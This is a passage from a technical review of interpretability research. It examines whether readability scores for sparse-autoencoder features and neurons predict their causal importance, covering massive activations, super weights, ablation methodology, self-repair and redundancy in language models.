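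The input score doesn't measure readability in the usual sense. A feature active on words that often come before "hair", such as "blonde" and "curly", could be easy to describe and still have an input score of 0. For evidence about descriptions, Arad and colleagues cite Paulo's finding that the quality of a feature's explanation correlates weakly and negatively, on average, with its causal role.

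Later studies also find that a feature's activity is an unreliable guide to steering. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents searching on their own found features whose activity separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these features worked reliably for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and methods, that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose them.

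*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measures the mismatch between scores and steering effects. For features chosen by the size of a statistical coefficient, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured steering effect, and in four sets of results it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. An attribution score, which estimates the effect of an intervention, had the right sign in at least 379 of 380 cases, even when the steering was strong.

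A feature that steers poorly may still be important. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output. Few features changed the output in a consistent direction. Unlike features tied to fixed information, such as a factual attribute, features associated with context-dependent operations had mostly diffuse effects. Such a feature could be readable and necessary but score badly on steering, because steering in a single direction doesn't reproduce what it does.

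### An earlier test of neuron descriptions

Researchers had found a similar gap for neurons before SAEs became popular. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written, using OpenAI's method, for neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the researchers sampled 300 of these.

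Even these descriptions were often wrong. The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples on which they were active fitted the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

A description with such errors can still score highly because OpenAI computed the score from ten texts, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about 2001, but this error will lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts, which is very unlikely.

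Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a set of neurons carries the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. For each task, they compared neurons chosen by the scores of the relevant descriptions with an equal number of random neurons.

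The neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as the random ones, except for the neurons for numbers, which changed it more often. Huang and colleagues also chose neurons that were active on the relevant words in the test sentences and inactive on the other words, and these had far larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

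In this experiment, a neuron's activity was therefore a good guide to its importance when the researchers measured it on the task itself. The written description was a poorer guide because it summarised a few texts from outside the task and left out much of the neuron's behaviour. The effects also required changing hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

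### How stable the scores are

A score that changes from one measurement to the next can't predict much. Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features at a time in SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and then changed one part of the scoring procedure while keeping the features the same. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the scores are no more alike for the same feature than for different ones. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

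| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but choosing different example texts from the same collection made a very large difference. For both scores, the ten highest-scoring features in one random draw of texts overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as two random sets of ten features would.

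Low agreement between scores on different text collections is less worrying, because a feature for computer code may be easier to describe on a collection that contains code. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which is harder to explain by specialisation because both are general collections. The choice of test texts also affected scores in early work on SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores were much lower on random text fragments than on a mix that included the most activating fragments, though SAE features still scored better than the baselines.

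Noise of this size would hide a real link between readability and importance. If a study measures importance without error, the correlation it observes is roughly

observed = true × √reliability

where reliability is the intraclass correlation. With the detection score's 0.18, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × 0.42 ≈ 0.21. A weak correlation between the scores and the effects of individual features is therefore partly what one should expect from noisy scores.

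Averages over many features are much more stable. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M varied only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. Wang and colleagues computed a score similar to detection for 1,000 features per SAE, using the same procedure for every SAE, so noise is less of a problem for their comparison than for comparisons between papers. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for every metric and both models, the choice of procedure accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture did. The architecture never accounted for more than 11%.

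Even a stable score could measure the wrong thing. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that a yes-or-no test of whether a feature activates can't detect errors about how strongly it activates. For each of 80 artificial features with known behaviour, they wrote a false description that swapped the texts that activate the feature strongly with those that activate it moderately. The true and false descriptions therefore predict activity on the same texts. Yes-or-no scores were higher for the true description on at most 22 of the 80 features. Zhang and Wang's alternative score, which has a language model rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature, was higher for the true description on all 80.

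They used this stricter test to compare features within each of more than 600 SAEs. For each feature, they measured dominance, its average share of total feature activation. The judge ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The most dominant features were thus slightly harder to describe. This is only indirect evidence about importance, because a feature can account for a large share of the activation without having a large effect on the output.

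### Scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used networks with random weights as a control, because no feature in such a network can be the product of learning. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with randomised weights. In some copies they also randomised the embeddings, the initial vectors that represent each token. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so repeated tokens had different vectors.

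In a test that scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones in many settings. Only the control with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones.

As in the random copies of BERT, information about the input may simply pass through the network. Each token has its own vector, and random layers turn it into another vector that still depends on the token, so an SAE can learn a feature for that token. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B model, one feature in layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe because it responds to a single word regardless of its meaning.

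Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. The trained networks had more abstract features, but the average score didn't reflect this.

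These results mean that a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. They also weaken the case for treating readable features as important. Many features of a random network score highly, but none can be important to good performance, because the network predicts text very badly with or without any one of them.

The results don't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. The experiment compares only averages across networks, so it doesn't show that the score is useless for comparing features within a trained network. The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

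Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They froze the feature directions at their random starting values in one version, and the weights that determine when a feature is active in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones.

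Soft-frozen SAEs did about as well as normal ones on a test of causal effects, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan without changing other facts about it, such as the language people speak there.

The soft-frozen SAEs are less random than they sound, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction that training moves it towards. In Gemma-2-2B's activation space, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so training can move these directions a long way towards meaningful ones. The fully frozen versions did worse, scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 on the causal test. When the weights that control feature activity were frozen, only about 30% of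 features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The causal test also involves learning which features to replace, so it measures the combined effect of a chosen group rather than the effect of each readable feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

Some scores pass this kind of check. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied SAEs for image models. A common score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Two other tests distinguished them clearly. One matched features to concepts that people had labelled in the images. The other used an image generator to change a single attribute of a picture, such as a bird's breast pattern from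 solid to spotted, and checked whether the matching features responded in the right direction.

The scores from labels and edits didn't always agree, though. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of bird photographs, the match with the labels improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature can match the label for spotted breasts in ordinary photographs because it responds to something that usually accompanies them. Changing only the breast exposes this. But the edits intervene on the picture, not the feature, so even a perfect response wouldn't show whether the image model uses the feature.

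## Whether the components that matter most are readable

Components with low interpretability scores can still be essential, though people who treat a high score as a sign of importance may ignore them. In the exclusive-or network, for example, the two essential units both have a class selectivity of zero. To find out whether this also happens in practice, researchers have to start with the components that have the largest effects and check whether anyone can describe them. Bau and colleagues did this in one layer of an image classifier and found that units important to many classes also matched visual concepts better. In language models, however, some of the most damaging removals on record are of parts that match no concept.

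### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a number in a language model's residual stream whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at a given layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. The massive activations always appear in the same two dimensions of the stream, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

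The researchers replaced these few numbers at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five tasks, where guessing would score about 40%:

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
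| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of roughly median size, which did no harm. This control is weak, because changing 0.2 to zero is a much smaller intervention than changing 2,000 to zero. Setting the massive activations to their average is a more informative test. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of only 141, so setting it to the mean barely changes it. The model needs a large number there, but not one that carries information about the text. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias term, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

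Most interpretability scores depend on how a component's activity varies, so a component with constant activity will score badly. If an activation on the first token averages 2,557 on sports articles and on every other kind of text, its class selectivity is (2,557 − 2,557) / (2,557 + 2,557) = 0. Detection scoring wouldn't help either, because it depends on which passages activate a component, and this one is active in every passage. A token-level score could be high, because "active on the first token" is an accurate description, but that description doesn't indicate that the model collapses without the activation.

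Size isn't a reliable sign of importance either. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
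| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting massive activations to their averages was almost always harmless, but the effect of zeroing them ranged from catastrophic to negligible. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse.

### A single critical weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced massive activations back to individual weights. In the last step of an MLP block, each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If one input and its weight are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum, so the positions of the input and output spikes identify the weight. Finding it takes one run on one prompt. They then removed the weight and repeated the search until the spikes were mostly gone. Most of the models they examined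 had no more than three of these "super weights", and none had more than six.

Llama-7B has one weight that Yu and colleagues call a "super weight". Setting it to zero lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.11% to 35.14% and raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight, accuracy was still 69.22% and perplexity was 6.08. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

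Removing the weight shrinks the massive activation by 75%. Restoring the activation to its original value recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight seems to have other effects too. The true share may be lower, because on two of the seven tasks the reported accuracy after restoration equals the original to the second decimal place. That is odd given that recovery on the other five tasks averaged only about 31%.

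Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu listed for five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, though accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone, which had no measurable effect. They also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest spikes on every sample, so the role of these weights doesn't depend on what a text is about.

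Large weights that seem important are not necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 60.65% to 26.3%, close to chance. Training 4,096 random weights from the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64.18%.

### A mechanism without a concept

Although no concept describes massive activations, researchers can explain in some detail how they arise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give this account:

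- The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. This turns almost any token's vector towards one particular direction, s.
- An early MLP block strongly amplifies whatever lies along s. If h is the block's input, the output in the affected dimensions is roughly λ(s · h)², where λ is a large constant, so doubling the alignment quadruples the output.
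- The residual stream carries the huge values forward until a late block adds similar values with the opposite sign.
- Each layer in between first divides the token's vector by its length. A few huge entries determine that length, so all the other entries shrink to almost nothing, and very different first tokens end up as nearly the same vector.

Many attention heads use this nearly constant vector as an attention sink, a default place to put their attention. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text, so the token's meaning is almost irrelevant.

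Researchers still disagree about the second step. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the approximation behind the quadratic formula held in only one of six models. They attribute the effect to a single entry in the MLP block's input. They tested LLaMA-3.2-1B on sequences of random tokens to rule out any influence of meaning. In one sequence, entry 894 was 8.8 on the first token, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value.

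They tested whether this entry was the cause by feeding the block random numbers instead of a token's vector. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in position 894, but not when it was in position 0 or 1742. This is because the block's weights make a single neuron account for almost all of the block's output when entry 894 is very large.

Other recent work examines how massive activations affect later layers. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that they work with normalisation to rescale all the other components. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they arise within a single layer and then keep a stable direction, which constrains later attention. Each account describes a function that people can understand and test. A component that scores low on a list of concepts may therefore still be understandable, because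 its role may concern the network's own workings rather than the content of the text.

Like class-selective units, massive activations can matter to a trained model even though an equally good model can develop without them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports on seven-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. The largest activation was 3,818 with standard normalisation but only 92 with a different arrangement of the normalisation steps, while perplexity was nearly the same (10.1 and 10.0).

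### Neurons chosen by their effect on grammar

Massive activations and super weights are extreme cases that affect almost everything a model does. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons with large effects on one specific behaviour, the agreement of verbs with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between two such prompts by an estimate of how strongly the output responds to that activation. This product, the neuron's attribution, approximates the effect of intervening on the neuron and avoids the need to run a separate intervention for each one.

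They then kept the neurons with the highest attribution, mean-ablated the rest, and computed

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, and m_empty is that preference with all the neurons ablated. If m is 4 for the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control agreement, and with about 200, faithfulness was nearly perfect.

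Many of these neurons had clear meanings. Arora and colleagues examined a larger circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have" and described five of its most important neurons by hand. One responds to plural nouns in several languages, and another is active just before forms of the verb "be". The automatic descriptions of the same neurons were often much vaguer. The description of the plural-noun neuron began "words indicating qualities or categories", and the description of a neuron that responds to plural subjects in English was about "direct references to objects or concepts".

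The gap was even wider for arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave the model every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and calculated each neuron's attribution on each sum. One neuron's attribution separated sums ending in 1 from all the others almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). Its automatic description was about the word "and" before lists, so a researcher who searched the descriptions for arithmetic neurons would have missed it. The neuron's role in addition is easy to state, but it shows up in which answers the neuron supports, and the description was based on general texts.

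These results show that neurons with large effects can be readable, but not how often they are. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the search returned a circuit of 257 neurons with high attribution, from which the researchers picked 23 (9%) for their particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted the 23 into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations of a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states.

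Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every circuit and were always active. This makes sense for explaining a single task, since such neurons carry little information specific to it. But the readable circuit then leaves out some neurons with high attribution because they have no specific role to describe. These neurons might provide constants that the model needs, as massive activations do, but Arora and colleagues didn't test this.

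### Activity and contribution

The arithmetic neuron was hard to describe from its activity and easy to describe from its effects. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, built a method around this difference. A unit's activation depends only on what it receives from earlier layers. Its contribution to the output also depends on what later layers do with it. In the simplest version,

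contribution = activation × slope

where the slope is how much the output rises per unit of activation. A unit with an activation of 10 and a slope of −0.3 contributes −3, while one with an activation of 2 and a slope of 2 contributes 4. The first unit is five times as active, but it pushes the network away from its answer. Melander and colleagues mainly used a refined version that averages the slope over several steps, so that the contributions add up to the output.

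In ResNet-50, an image classifier, contributions were concentrated in fewer feature maps than activations were at every depth the researchers examined. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the contributions instead of the activations, to find groups of feature maps that act together. These groups matched image classes more closely than groups found from activations did, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoders never saw the class labels. Some units may therefore seem unreadable only because researchers are trying to describe their activity rather than their contributions.

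The groups also had class-specific effects. Removing the 2% of feature maps most closely tied to the "black widow" class greatly reduced accuracy on pictures of these spiders but left other classes largely unaffected. In a vision transformer, groups based on contributions again worked better than groups based on activations, but removal was less effective than in convolutional networks. Melander and colleagues tested the groups that best matched each class, so the experiment doesn't show whether groups that match no class matter less.

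### Neurons that shift a decision

A component can also control an answer without holding much of the information that the answer should depend on. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied this in language models that accept speech. The models received a person's description of a picture, as speech or text, and had to classify the speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. Unlike Arora and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues chose neurons by their activity. For each answer, they selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose activation frequency was higher than for the other answer by the largest margin, using recordings that the model had classified correctly and confidently.

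Five of the eight models did the task well enough for the analysis. In three of those five, zeroing the chosen neurons shifted decisions far more than zeroing random neurons from the same layers. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing neurons that were more active for healthy speakers changed 88% of its correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random neurons. Of the eight neuron sets with the strongest effects, six also had significantly larger effects than neurons with similar overall activity.

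The main effect of these neurons was to move the decision threshold, though they could easily be mistaken for detectors of healthy speech. Suppose three recordings have impairment scores of −1.5, −0.5 and 1, and the model classifies a speaker as impaired whenever the score is above zero. Adding 2 to each score gives 0.5, 1.5 and 3, so all three speakers are now classified as impaired, but their ranking is unchanged. For the four sets of neurons with the largest effects, a constant shift explained 61% to 91% of the change in scores.

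Information about the diagnosis was spread much more widely. A simple classifier trained on the activations of the chosen neurons reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. Classifiers trained on equally large random sets of neurons did almost as well, even though zeroing such sets had little effect on the models' decisions. With only eight neurons, classifiers trained on the chosen ones scored 0.118 higher on average than those trained on random ones, but this gap had mostly closed at a few hundred neurons.

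## How far removal tests can be trusted

Most of these studies judge a score by how well it predicts the damage from removing components, so errors in measuring that damage distort the assessment of the score. Noise weakens the correlation and can make a good score look useless. If the errors inflate the damage from high-scoring components specifically, the score can appear to predict importance when it doesn't.

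### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, each attention layer has 12 heads, and each head outputs 64 numbers per token. The layer joins these outputs and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Each of the 768 can depend on all 12 heads, so to remove a head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the projection. Zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers afterwards is easier to code, but it removes a little of every head's output without removing any head completely.

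Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs of 3 and 5, and its projection returns their sum and difference, 8 and −2. Without the first head, it would return 5 and −5, and without the second, 3 and 3. Zeroing the first number the projection returns gives 0 and −2, which matches neither case.

Juli Huang found this mistake in an existing program and measured its consequences in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. GPT-2 small read four random words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang removed each of the model's 144 heads in both ways and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Results were similar for DistilGPT2, a smaller model (r = 0.001, again with no shared heads).

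A study with this mistake would probably find no relationship between importance and any score, however good the score was. The mistake doesn't affect the pruning of CLIP's heads, because Madasu and colleagues zeroed the attention weights, which act before the projection. Researchers can quickly rule it out, as Huang did, by checking that the intervention zeroes the chosen head's numbers and leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged.

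### Accuracy at the floor and the ceiling

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of a set of simple additions. Removing part of the model therefore can't lower its accuracy on the additions, and it lowers accuracy on copying only if the damage is large enough to change the model's first choice.

The log-probability of the right answer still varies in both cases. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which would reduce the probability to about 0.29. If no other word has a probability above 0.29, the model still gives the right answer, so accuracy stays the same even though the right answer has lost about a third of its probability.

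Floors and ceilings usually make a score look worse than it is, because they hide differences between components that matter and components that don't. But a floor can also make a label look better than it is. If someone removed "copying heads" from a model that already failed at addition, and used addition as the comparison task, accuracy could fall only on copying. They might conclude that the heads were specific to copying, but removing any set of heads that affected copying would give the same result.

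### Controls and new data

The top of any ranking is partly luck, so Juli Huang chose the five heads on one half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974). Huang then compared the five with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer but none of the chosen ones:

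| Heads | Average fall in log-probability | Range of the middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets did as much damage as the five chosen heads. Four of the five are in the first two layers, and controls from the same layers did somewhat more damage than fully random ones, so depth accounts for a small part of the effect. The control results took little extra work because Huang averaged single-head effects that were already available, but this means that they don't show what happens when five heads are missing at once.

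The heads may not matter for copying in particular. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets, but about 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. In a second run with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets equalled it. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the difference was 0.492 and no random set reached it. A study that measured only copying would have labelled the heads in both models "copying heads", but the evidence supports that label only in DistilGPT2.

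Weak controls usually make scores look better than they are, as the unequal group sizes did in CLIP. Controls that are more active than the high-scoring components make scores look worse than they are, so the study of speech models also compared its neurons with equally active ones.

### Self-repair

Removing a component changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token (a logit is the number that the model converts into a probability). The total effect is how much that logit changes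 when researchers replace the layer's output and let all the later layers recompute.

If later layers only built on the replaced layer's work, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct one. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Run the model normally and record every layer's direct effect.
2. Replace the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt.
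3. Let the later layers run on the altered residual stream, and record their direct effects again.
4. Subtract the first set of direct effects from the second.

After a layer was removed, a later attention layer raised the preferred token's logit more than before, and some late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit, so a removal test there would record less than a third of the layer's direct contribution.

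Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports it in several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit.

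Part of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains grows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling therefore hides more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

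They traced another part to neurons that were already counteracting the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of standing opposition is the single explanation. They studied four language models judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved those neurons' activations in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured later components' contributions at each step. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components followed a straight line, whereas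 a backup that switched on after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Of those 68 components, 52 worked against the signal. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, but changing an activation to its value on another statement need not shorten the vector as removing a head does.

Ahmad and colleagues picked all 81 components in the experiment because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". The components' labels correctly indicated their subject, but not whether a component supported the verdict, opposed it or had no effect on it.

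Components often oppose each other even when none has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The correction was also stronger when the previous layer's output was stronger.

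GPT-2 does not show that pattern, but it has documented backup heads. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three "name mover" heads help the model predict "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each head separately.

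To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect in the intact model and again without the name movers, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single removals. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general. Removing the name movers did much more harm when the researchers held the heads they had found at their normal outputs.

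Self-repair tends to make scores look worse than they are. The name movers are among the easiest heads in GPT-2 to describe, but they would seem hardly to matter in a test that removed only them. McGrath and colleagues suspect that more important components are more likely to have this protection. If so, removal tests understate importance most for the most important components. Repair also varies with depth. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, found that one model recovered from the removal of some layers but usually not early ones. A component can therefore seem more important than one in another layer only because the model compensates less for its removal.

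Whether this is an error depends partly on definition. A head with working backups is dispensable for someone who wants to shrink a model, but not for someone who wants to know how the intact model reaches its answer. Kadem and Zheng trace the difficulty to the assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present.

### Removing a unit or removing a feature

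Redundancy can hide a component's importance even when no later component compensates for its removal. Oskin (2026) built a small language model in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* in which some MLP units compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". Fewer than ten of these units had a clear two-part meaning. One in the first layer distinguishes punctuation and function words, such as "the", from content words, such as "Nintendo". Removing its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats.

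Oskin then removed the feature instead of the unit. If v is the direction of length 1 along which the unit's feature lies, and x is the layer's output, the intervention is

x′ = x − (x · v)v

Deleting the direction v removes everything that any unit in the layer writes along it. This raised the model's loss 148 times as much as deleting a random direction did, and the damage was greater at function words. For a unit that detects sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

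These ratios probably exaggerate the features' importance. The layer's output may vary much more along the chosen directions than along a random one, so deleting them changes the output more. A stricter control would delete a random direction along which the output varies about as much. Still, the difference from the single-unit result is large enough to matter.

Larger removals also pointed to redundancy. Removing all the logical units in the model at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5. But removing an equal number of random ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the increase from removing all the logical units at once was not specific to them.

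A researcher who tests single units will underrate a score that correctly identifies features the network uses. Testing directions can overrate the score, because it credits one readable unit with the effect of every unit that carries the same feature. Oskin concludes more narrowly that when a readable unit is active, the network is probably using the feature at that moment. This is good evidence about the feature, but showing that the unit itself matters requires the single-unit test.

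### Replacement values the network never sees

The value that replaces a removed component can mislead later layers. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one, or put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

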